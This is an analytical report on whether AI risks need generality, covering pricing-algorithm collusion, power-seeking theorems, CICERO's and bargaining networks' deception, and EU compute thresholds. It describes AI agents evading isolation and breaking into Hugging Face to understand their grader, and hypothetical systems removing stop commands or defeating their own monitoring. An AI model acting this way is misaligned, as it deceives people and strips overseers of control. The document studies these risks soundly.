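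To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when each firm sets its best price given the other's. Monopoly profit is what it would earn if one owner set both prices. Suppose two petrol stations would each make £1,000 a day if they competed and £1,500 if they had the same owner. If each actually makes £1,400, the index is (1,400 − 1,000) / (1,500 − 1,000) = 0.8, meaning they have gained 80% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

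The pricing programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Adding firms reduced the score without bringing it to zero. In the main setting it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their earlier high prices. The first firm's gain from its price cut was smaller than its losses afterwards. Human cartels use the same threat of retaliation to deter members from cutting prices, but no programmer had written it into these programs.

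It is less certain that this happens in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years at one price change a day, but less than a year at one a minute, and companies can also train their programs in simulation first. The two simulated firms also used the same kind of algorithm, and real competitors may use different kinds.

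*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in about 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both had apparently adopted the software but not when only one had, as one would expect if the programs had learned to avoid competing. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, based on changes in how the stations set prices.

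### Newer results on trading algorithms

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2022) found similar behaviour in simulated financial markets. The same kind of learning program set prices for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a security. The programs learned to guard against losses to better-informed customers, as economic theory predicts. They also charged more than the competitive price, though by less as the number of market makers grew.

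In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated programs that trade on private information about an asset's value. Competing programs should each trade heavily, which moves the price towards that value and leaves little profit. Instead, the programs traded less heavily and kept earning more than competition would allow.

They did this in two ways, depending on the market. Where the programs could tell clearly from prices how much others were trading, they learned to trade cautiously until the price suggested that another program had stopped doing so, and then to trade aggressively. This resembles the retaliation in Calvano's experiment. In noisier markets, they could not detect such a change, but they still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. When heavy trading led to a large loss through bad luck, they gave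 it up before trying it often enough to learn that it was profitable on average. All the programs had this flaw, so they all became too cautious.

Better learning might not restore competition. A more skilled program might overcome the flaw and trade competitively, or it might become better at noticing and punishing competitors. Regulators who look only for signs of retaliation would miss the cases that come from shared mistakes.

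### Intent, expertise and stopping the harm

Narrow AI systems differ from general-purpose AI in who intends the harm, what a user needs to know, and what people can do once something goes wrong.

| System | Source of any harmful intent | What the user needs to know | Main ways to stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool | The user | Biology and specialist software | Restrict access before release, control materials and screen DNA orders |
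| Interacting trading or pricing programs | Usually nobody | Only how to run the business | Pause trading or change the market's rules |
| General-purpose model | A user or outside attacker, or nobody | How to ask in ordinary language | Refusals, monitoring, or withdrawing the service |

Intent can be hard to judge even when a company can see what its users are doing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a September 2026 case in which Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its models' biological safeguards. The company did not claim that they meant any harm. Anthropic could detect the bypassing because its models run on computers it controls. Developers of biological tools that people download and run themselves usually cannot see how those tools are used.

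Language models and biological tools also help different people. A chatbot can explain a procedure to a beginner, whereas some biological tools could let experts carry out deadlier attacks, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues. General-purpose agents may now be weakening this distinction by operating the biological tools for their users.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language models as agents. Many scored about 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for an isolated function, but all did worse on questions that described realistic design problems. The agents could carry out some basic operations with two tools, though most did not do so consistently. Closed models, which developers run on their own servers, often refused tasks that seemed risky. The researchers worked only on computers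 and did not check whether any of the designs would work. Their results suggest that agents may reduce the expertise needed, but do not suggest that a beginner with an agent could build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), adds that many biological tools only classify or interpret data, and considers these less concerning than tools that design or optimise something.

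Nobody can recall an open tool once other people have copies. Governments cannot rely on controlling computing power either. Some rules for general-purpose AI apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, but Zakaria points out that developers can build many biological tools with modest resources. Much of the remaining protection therefore has to come from controls on laboratories, materials and DNA synthesis, which apply to anyone who wants to make a weapon, whether or not they use AI.

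Markets are easier to interrupt because traders have to use an exchange, and the exchange can stop them all at once. Soon after the crash, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. American regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. A pause doesn't help with pricing programs that have settled on high prices, because they can carry on afterwards. Competition law is also hard to apply to them, because a ban on price-fixing usually requires proof of an agreement, and there was none between these programs.

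Replacing narrow programs with general-purpose models would not solve this. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, far sooner than Calvano's programs. Small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went.

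### Whether these are failures of narrow AI

A sceptic can object that none of this shows narrow systems failing the way general-purpose systems do. Someone who uses a drug-discovery model to look for poisons is misusing a tool that works. The flash crash came from a fault in how the market was organised, and the exchange ended it with a five-second pause. On this view, the remedies are biosecurity and financial regulation, and calling these cases AI failures is confusing.

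The objection is right about the biological tools, because the harm depends on a person who wants it and can overcome the physical barriers. These tools are evidence that a narrow system can contribute to a catastrophe, but not that it would pursue one by itself.

The objection is only partly right about the flash crash. Market rules made it possible, but the fund's program also had a poor objective, which counted volume and ignored price. Unlike Pan's traffic controllers, which learned to exploit their objective, the program followed a fixed rule in conditions where the rule no longer made sense. This is closer to what happened with MCAS.

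The pricing programs are the hardest case for the sceptic. They delivered the profit their owners wanted, but no person intended the retaliation that kept prices high, and neither firm's program could have produced it without the other's. General-purpose systems also cause harm through strategies that nobody asked for, but here a table of 3,375 numbers was enough to do this. Customers paid the higher prices, and a firm that tested its own program would have recorded the higher profit as a success.

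## Whether loss of control requires generality

In a loss of control, people can no longer switch an AI system off. By contrast, a company that finds its pricing program has kept prices high can switch the program off, and the program will do nothing to prevent it. Many researchers think an AI system could stop people from switching it off only if it could do many different things. If they are right, a narrow system can be extremely skilled and still carry almost none of this risk.

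### The argument from autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks, which is roughly skill. He thinks the most acute dangers arise when a system has high levels of all three.

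Experts from 13 countries adopted this argument in a statement of research priorities they wrote in Singapore in 2026. They give AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that is easy to control because it is intelligent in one field but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower is another example, because it is only autonomous. A future self-driving car that outdrives every human would be both autonomous and intelligent, but they still consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it would not be general.

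Neither text sets out the argument step by step, but it seems to need these premises:

1. People permanently lose control of a system only if it can defeat their attempts to stop it.
2. A capable system has a reason to defeat those attempts whatever its goal, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.
3. People have many unrelated ways to stop a system, such as pressing a button, cutting the power, freezing a bank account or getting a court order.
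4. To defeat all of these, a system must act without permission (autonomy), act well (intelligence) and do so in many different fields (generality).

Aguirre supports the second premise by comparing AI systems to corporations. A company that pursues only profit may seek political influence, become secretive and undermine research that shows its products to be harmful, because these protect its profit. The comparison does not depend on how many kinds of task a system can perform.

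Generality matters in the fourth premise. A top chess program makes moves nobody can predict, but it won't do anything except play chess. Keep the Future Human's *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks* describes narrow AI as predictable in its scope and behaviour but not in its results, whereas all three can be unpredictable in a general-purpose system. People who want to stop a narrow system at least know where it can act. Aguirre also cites Ashby's law from control theory, which holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary. This implies that a mower is easier to control than a chatbot, but a program that runs a national power grid also has only one task and may operate thousands of switches.

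The first premise is the weakest. Aguirre himself describes people handing decisions to AI because their competitors do, until they can't switch it off, just as they can't switch off the internet. This can happen without any system outwitting anyone. If a city's hospitals and food deliveries all depended on one excellent AI traffic controller, officials might find that turning it off would do too much harm, however narrow it was.

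A narrow program can also escape control by copying itself. The Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988, did little else. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but because that check could be fooled, it installed another anyway about one time in seven. The copies accumulated until computers slowed to a halt. The worm's creator could not stop it, and administrators needed days to remove it. The worm was not AI, and people did regain control, but it spread autonomously with almost no intelligence.

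### Adding abilities to a self-driving car

The car in the example may be less narrow than it looks. Aguirre notes that a fairly small AI system can drive tolerably well, but driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the real world. A car that drives better than any person would have to understand a police officer's wave and know that a child may follow a ball into the road. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model they built on Google's general-purpose Gemini.

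Suppose, though, that the car can only steer, brake and accelerate. A fault could kill its passengers, and the car might outrun the police, but it would stop when its battery ran out.

If one program coordinated 3,000 of these cars, it would still only drive, but its mistakes could block a city. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many of Waymo's taxis stopped in the street and held up traffic. A fleet rewarded for short journeys might also learn to park a few empty cars where they hold back everyone else, much as Pan's traffic controller learned to park on a ramp. Coordination makes the harm larger but no harder to stop, because officials could order the company to cut the radio link and the fleet would have no way to contest the order.

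If the fleet also negotiates the price of charging but can only make bids, it may learn to keep prices at a level that benefits it, as pricing programs do. It may also learn to mislead. In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained small networks to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Some of the networks feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Deception therefore doesn't require generality, though these networks could deceive only about books, hats and balls. The fleet would need something like a general-purpose language model to talk a city official out of impounding its cars.

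Being able to buy things changes little if the fleet can pay only for electricity and tyres. If it can pay anyone for anything, it can buy the abilities it lacks, for example by hiring a lawyer or renting a general-purpose agent. But a program trained only on traffic has no obvious way to learn that a lawyer could help.

Finally, if the fleet could repair its own software to keep as many cars as possible in service, it might treat a remote stop command as a fault and remove it, because the command takes cars out of service. It could do this without any wish to survive, just as the simple programs called "watchdogs", which engineers have long used, restart another program whenever it stops. Engineers can disable a watchdog because they know where it is and what it does, but they might not understand code that the fleet had rewritten. They could still tow the cars away or cut off their electricity.

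Software repair weakens control more than the other abilities because it gives the fleet access to its own safeguards. The company could deny the fleet that access without making it worse at driving. Repairing any part of a car's software is also close to a general skill, and the systems that do it well today are mostly language models.

With unrestricted versions of all four abilities, the fleet would be a general-purpose agent that also operates cars, so the example doesn't show people losing control of a system that stayed narrow. But the company could have had an ordinary commercial reason for adding each ability, and Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others.

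### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Mathematical results on power-seeking seem able to settle whether breadth matters for loss of control. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. They define the power of a state of the world as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions.

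For example, suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among n other final states. Give each final state a reward drawn at random from the same distribution, and suppose the agent cares mainly about the long run. It should then head for the state with the highest reward. Each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to have it, so the probability that the best choice avoids the off switch is

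n / (n + 1).

With one alternative to being switched off, the probability is 50%. With three alternatives it is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%.

This calculation and the theorems depend on how many different outcomes the agent can reach, not on how many kinds of task it can perform. An agent that can perform more kinds of task can usually reach more outcomes, but so can one with a faster car or a larger board.

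It also matters whether the world for which the agent is optimal includes the off switch. A chess program's world is the board, so the theorems might lead us to expect it to keep its pieces mobile, but they imply nothing about whether it resists being unplugged. Suppose instead that a car earns one point per trip, and that engineers will switch it off after 10 trips unless it drives out of radio range, which would mean missing 20 trips. If the car would make 1,000 trips with no shutdown or detour, its best policy is to leave, which earns 980 points instead of 10 and requires only its ordinary driving ability.

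A real car would probably not behave this way. It would have to learn during training that leaving is beneficial, and it can't learn that in a simulator where nobody ever switches a car off. The theorems also concern most possible reward functions, but engineers choose only one, which could be an exception. If they subtracted 2,000 points for leaving radio range, the best policy would be to stay. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and often can't observe everything relevant, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

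### Specialised systems that plan

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on power-seeking AI, uses a different set of three properties that doesn't include generality. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises them as advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model accurately represents what it could gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

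Carlsmith regards specialisation as a way to reduce the risk, since a system that is competent in only one field has fewer means of gaining power. But he warns that a specialised system can still plan and be strategically aware, and that such a system can be dangerous.

He gives the example of an AI system that is meant to supply electricity to two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep control. It would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take back the grid. To plan these actions, the system would need to know about other computers and the engineers, but it could know about them and still have only one job.

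Carlsmith's list therefore still includes one part of generality, which is broad knowledge rather than a wide range of tasks. Developers can easily give a system fewer tasks, but experiments with pruning show that narrowing its knowledge is much harder if they built it on a language model.

Even systems with very little knowledge can learn to take control of useful objects. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a small world containing boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to lock boxes in place as barricades, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over them, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The rewards depended only on who could see whom, so the agents learned to control these objects without being directly rewarded for it. Carlsmith treats this as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources but says it's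 unclear how much the agents were planning.

### Planning inside chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have found clearer evidence of planning by looking inside networks that play games. Strong chess programs combine a network with a search through possible moves, as KataGo does in Go, so all the planning might come from the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the search.

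Researchers chose difficult chess positions that a neural network solved correctly, then disturbed its internal activity one square at a time. Disturbing the activity for the square where a piece would land two moves later harmed the network's choice of move unusually badly. They also trained a simple decoder that identified that later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The network apparently uses information about later moves to choose the first one, at least in positions like these.

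Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. On hard levels, it sometimes walked in circles first, which gave it more time to compute, and extra computing time improved its performance. The researchers could predict its later moves from its internal activity and change them by altering that activity.

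These two networks learned to plan without being programmed to, and each was trained only on its own game, so planning needs very little breadth. But their plans concern chess pieces and boxes, and nothing in their training could have taught them that a person can switch them off.

### Whether CICERO deceived its opponents

A system that plays the board game Diplomacy has to deal with people. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta announced CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. One part of the program predicted the other players' moves and planned its own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan.

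Meta's researchers tried to make CICERO largely honest by training it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning at the time. They said that when it broke a promise, it had usually recalculated and changed its plan. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes this. It describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to trick England, then promised England support and told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, it says, CICERO went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

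Researchers on AI deception often define deception as causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. By that definition, the trick on England clearly counts, whether or not CICERO had anything like an intention. The excuse about the girlfriend is more doubtful, because a language model trained on the messages of human players might produce one like it without any plan.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had CICERO play about two dozen more games against people and concluded that it won mainly through good strategy. They found it comparatively weak at deception and persuasion, so its lies probably explain less of its success than the well-known examples suggest.

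CICERO is also an imperfect example of a narrow system. Its language model learned from ordinary internet text before Meta trained it on Diplomacy, so part of its ability to talk to people came from broad training. Facebook's bargaining networks had no such background, so they are better evidence that a narrow system can learn to mislead. Neither system could deceive anyone about anything outside its game or resist being switched off.

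### Tools, services and the pressure to build agents

If danger requires all three of Aguirre's properties, developers can avoid it by leaving one out. Aguirre calls the result Tool AI. It includes both narrow systems, such as a bot that bids at auctions, and general-purpose systems that are weak or only answer questions. He considers systems with two of the three properties riskier than those with one, and thinks managing the former will take major effort. He also wants guarantees, meaning a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it.

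Developers could combine such tools into something general and highly capable. Eric Drexler developed a version of this idea, called comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his proposal, many separate systems, including some that develop new services, each do a bounded job with limited time and resources. For example, a service that designs a chip doesn't decide whether to manufacture it. Society would get the benefits of general AI without any single system pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

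Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, who propose non-agentic AI as the safer path, are concerned that narrow agents might collude. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this by making the systems different from one another and limiting what they can communicate. The pricing programs support only part of his answer. They kept prices high without communicating, so limits on communication would not have stopped them, but they also ran the same kind of algorithm, which Drexler would have designers avoid.

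In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen doubts that AI tools will remain tools, arguing that agents have two advantages. A tool has to wait for a person to approve its suggestion, so a company that lets its system act directly will be faster than competitors that don't. An agent can also choose which data to learn from and which calculations are worth doing, which makes it more intelligent. Owners of virtual assistants have already begun letting them act without approval for each step.

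Gwern's argument concerns autonomy, while Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) gives a reason to expect more breadth. Developers can train a system directly on a task if they can repeat it millions of times, as they can with Go. They can't do this for running a company, because each attempt takes years and no two are alike. Ngo therefore expects AI to learn such jobs by generalising from skills it acquired elsewhere, much as human managers do. If he is right, narrow systems will do well at tasks with plentiful data and quick feedback, and competition will favour general systems for the jobs with the most authority.

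Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has described how people could lose control without any one AI system being general. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he imagines many systems that each pursue a measurable goal, such as fewer reported crimes or higher quarterly profits, in place of what people want. The figures keep improving while people understand less and less of what produces them, until nobody can change course. This is closer to people handing over control than to AI taking it. It also makes the first premise of Aguirre's argument seem too strong, because no system has to defeat an attempt to stop it.

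### Which steps of the Hugging Face intrusion needed breadth

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of general-purpose agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No game-playing system or self-driving car has done this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

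The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI had a way to regain control, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. But for about a week, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agents had done.

The break-in needed breadth less than any other step. A system trained only to find and exploit weaknesses in computers could in principle have done it, and simple worms have been breaking into computers for decades. Coordination doesn't obviously need breadth either, since the hide-and-seek agents worked in teams, but an unplanned exchange of tens of thousands of messages and files is much easier for systems that share a language.

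The agents' choice of target is harder to explain without breadth. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Pan's traffic controllers also exploited a score, but they found their exploit by trial and error inside the simulation. The agents went outside their task and searched another company's computers, apparently for an explanation of the score. Doing this requires knowledge that a grader exists and some idea of where information about it might be.

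This points to an exception to Aguirre's rule. Skill at driving doesn't help a system defeat its off switch, but a hacking system's off switch, monitoring and access rules are all software. A specialist in computer security could therefore learn to defeat many of its own safeguards without leaving its field. It would still have trouble with a court order or a power cut, but if it had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, cutting the power to one machine might not be enough to stop it.

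### What the 2026 review of the evidence adds

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is the most systematic evaluation of the evidence. Three raters examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They asked whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They rated a property "weakly plausible" if the best evidence for it was positive but had significant flaws, and "speculative" if the evidence was very poor or contradictory. These labels describe the quality of the evidence and don't estimate the probability of a loss of control.

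The review covers only language models, but one can go through its list and ask whether a narrow system has shown anything similar.

| Property | Rating for general-purpose AI | Closest example in a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Traffic controllers that parked a car on a ramp |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible | CoinRun agents that ran past the coin |
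| Agency | Weakly plausible | Sokoban networks that plan, but only within the game |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Bargaining networks that feigned interest in an item |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | CICERO, though it persuaded people less well than it planned |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Computer worms, which are not AI |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | No clear example |
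| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | No clear example |

Narrow systems have shown simple forms of several of these properties, and the evidence for goal misgeneralisation is better in narrow systems than in general ones. The review includes only one study of that property, in which models trained on insecure code became broadly malicious, and the raters doubted whether this was goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun experiments, which used narrow game-playing agents, isolate it much more clearly.

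The two properties with no narrow example, situational awareness and self-preservation, both seem to depend on a system having information about itself. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and self-preservation in the review's sense means resisting shutdown. A system could avoid shutdown without any such knowledge, as the car that leaves radio range does, but only if its training happened to reward that. A system that knows what an off switch is can work out how to avoid shutdown in a situation it has never met. Developers currently give systems this knowledge mostly by training them on enormous amounts of human text, which also makes them general.

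Even in general-purpose models, the evidence for self-preservation and situational awareness was limited. Both studies of self-preservation put models in artificial crises and strongly prompted them to protect a goal, so the models may have been playing a role. The strongest study of situational awareness found evidence against it. The rating for situational awareness also depended unusually heavily on judgement, as stricter raters would have chosen "highly implausible" and more generous ones "weakly plausible". All the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and by mid-2026 newer ones could often tell when researchers were testing them, so this rating is probably out of date.

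The review cannot show whether generality is necessary for loss of control. It treats generality as one of four components of agency, alongside autonomy, goal complexity and the ability to affect the world, and doesn't rate it separately. It includes no narrow systems for comparison and leaves out cases in which people gradually hand over control. To test Aguirre's claim directly, researchers would need to compare systems with equal autonomy and skill but different breadth, and see which ones get around a restriction. They would also have to vary how much information each system has about its overseers, because a narrow system with that information might behave more like a general-purpose agent than like a self-driving car.

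## Where laws and researchers draw the boundary

Researchers need an agreed measure of breadth to compare systems that differ in it, but they don't have one. Lawmakers have had to choose a measure anyway, because legal duties depend on it. Uuk and colleagues report a survey of start-ups, conducted while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, in which 45% said their products were general-purpose systems under the draft definition and 13% weren't sure. The draft definition was so broad that it might have covered linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

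Legislators can also make mistakes by not drawing a boundary. Wang, Selbst and colleagues describe a New Mexico bill that covered content-generating software but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind its outputs. A lender can list the factors in its credit model, such as income and missed payments, but a chatbot developer has no such list.

### Training, tasks and adaptability

Wang and colleagues classify systems by how developers trained them. They define a general-purpose system as one that developers train through self-supervision and do not also train for a specific task. In self-supervised training, an algorithm hides part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and the network learns to predict it, so nobody has to label examples. The network forms an internal representation of the data that also helps it with tasks it was not trained for.

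Wang and colleagues still count a model as general-purpose after it has been fine-tuned for one job. A language model fine-tuned to sort letters into five groups would be general-purpose, while a program trained from scratch for the same task would be narrow. This fits the evidence that fine-tuned models keep much of what they learned earlier. Regulators could apply this distinction by reading the developer's records, without running the system.

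But the test depends on how developers train models today. DeepMind's Gato, a neural network from 2022, could perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning photographs and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its developers had trained it on examples of these tasks, so it does not fit Wang and colleagues' definition well, even though it was not built for a single purpose.

Another option is to count the tasks a system can do. Uuk and colleagues discuss a proposal for an official EU list of tasks, under which a system would be general-purpose if people could foresee it performing at least, say, ten of them without substantial changes. The result would depend heavily on how finely the list divides work. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, contains about 19,500 task statements but also groups work into about 300 broader activities, or roughly 65 statements per activity.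 It treats recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate tasks. A program that does only one of the broader activities could therefore easily pass a ten-task threshold on the longer list but fail it on the shorter one.

Counting the tasks a system can do also requires a minimum standard of performance. A simple autocomplete program can in principle write an entire report word by word, but the report would be poor. Uuk and colleagues therefore consider a separate approach based on performance, measured by benchmark scores. They warn that developers could stay below the threshold to avoid regulation, by supporting fewer tasks or making their systems score badly on the tests.

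*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, places AI systems on a grid with six levels of skill, from no AI to outperforming every human, and two columns for breadth, narrow and general. In the original version, the chess program Stockfish is at the top of the narrow column, and ChatGPT is near the bottom of the general one, at about the level of an unskilled person. With only two columns, the grid is little help in classifying a system that falls between them. It also defines generality in terms of non-physical tasks, so a robot would not count as general for being able to cook, clean and mend clothes.

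Adaptability is harder to reduce to a list. The test is how easily a system learns a new task, for example from a short description or a few examples. A language model can often attempt a task that its developers never considered, as the players of *AI Dungeon* discovered. An adaptive flight controller would fail because it adapts to new conditions but not to new tasks. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide how much retraining counts as easy. Uuk and colleagues add that some systems without a fixed purpose can't learn new tasks from only a few examples.

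Their last approach looks for emergent abilities, which appear as developers make a model larger or train it for longer. Such abilities are good evidence of generality, but failing to find them proves little, because a model may have abilities that nobody has discovered. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches, though they recommend considering all four together. A regulator would need considerable expertise to do this for every model on the market.

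### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different products. These are tests of tasks and adaptability, although the definition also mentions self-supervised training as typical. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a simpler test, since the Commission thought it impossible to list all the relevant tasks. A model is presumably general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

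- Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

Developers of large language models can estimate the number of operations with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

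A model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold when it is trained on 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) tokens, or about 17 trillion. The Commission chose the figure with models of this size in mind, because the Act's preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general.

The Commission checked the threshold of 10²³ operations against eight unnamed models. These examples show that a smaller model can take more computation to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² operations and puts it under the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ operations and puts it over. The image-generating model is almost exactly at the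 threshold. Developers may choose their own estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, so two honest estimates for that model could fall on different sides.

The first draft proposed a threshold of 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. A model with a billion parameters would have reached that threshold with only 1.7 trillion tokens of training data. The Commission explains that some of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profit groups, and that it decided these did not represent what the Act should cover.

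### Why specialised models fall outside

The Commission gives several examples of models that are not general-purpose even though their training took 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. Models that play chess or predict the weather fail the second condition because they don't generate language, images from text or video from text. A model that transcribes speech meets both conditions, because a transcript is text. The Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it can do well, and treats models that read text aloud or compose songs the same way.

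A model below the threshold of 10²³ operations also counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be competent at a wide range of tasks. Gato might have been a candidate, since its training took only about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The threshold therefore sorts the easy cases quickly, but the hard ones still depend on how many distinct tasks are enough. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that "significant generality" still has no definition. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

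The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of other models don't have these duties, however much computation they used in training. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

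Companies that adapt someone else's model usually avoid a developer's duties too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they take on these duties only if their changes use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The supplier of a clinic's booking assistant would rarely fine-tune a model that much. The original developer remains responsible for the underlying model, and the supplier must follow any rules that apply to the finished product.

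### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a hard case for the Commission's test. It is a biological model that learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, much as a language model predicts the next word. The largest version has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. If each letter counts as a token, its training took

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

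which is 22 times the threshold. This is a rough estimate because the formula is meant for a type of network called a transformer, and Evo 2 has a different design. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters, comes to almost exactly 10²³.

However, Evo 2 writes DNA, which is text only in the trivial sense that a computer stores it as a string of As, Cs, Gs and Ts. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and images and video because they have so many uses. Evo 2 therefore probably fails the second condition, and it is closer to the excluded models of weather and physical systems than to a chatbot.

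The Commission could still classify Evo 2 as general-purpose under the exception for models with unusual breadth. Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, help locate genes and propose new DNA sequences, some of it without extra training. The Commission would have to decide whether these are distinct tasks or parts of the single task of modelling DNA. Even if it classified Evo 2 as general-purpose, the effect would be modest, because the model's estimated training compute is well below 10²⁵ operations and the Act exempts freely available open-source models from several of the ordinary duties. Whether someone could misuse a biological tool doesn't depend on its legal category.

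### The disagreement over AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, appears on both sides of the boundary. A 2023 British government paper and Morris and colleagues both classify it as narrow. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2021 version as lacking generality, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes AlphaFold 3 in a table of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, which came out five months later, so the two documents don't come from rival camps.

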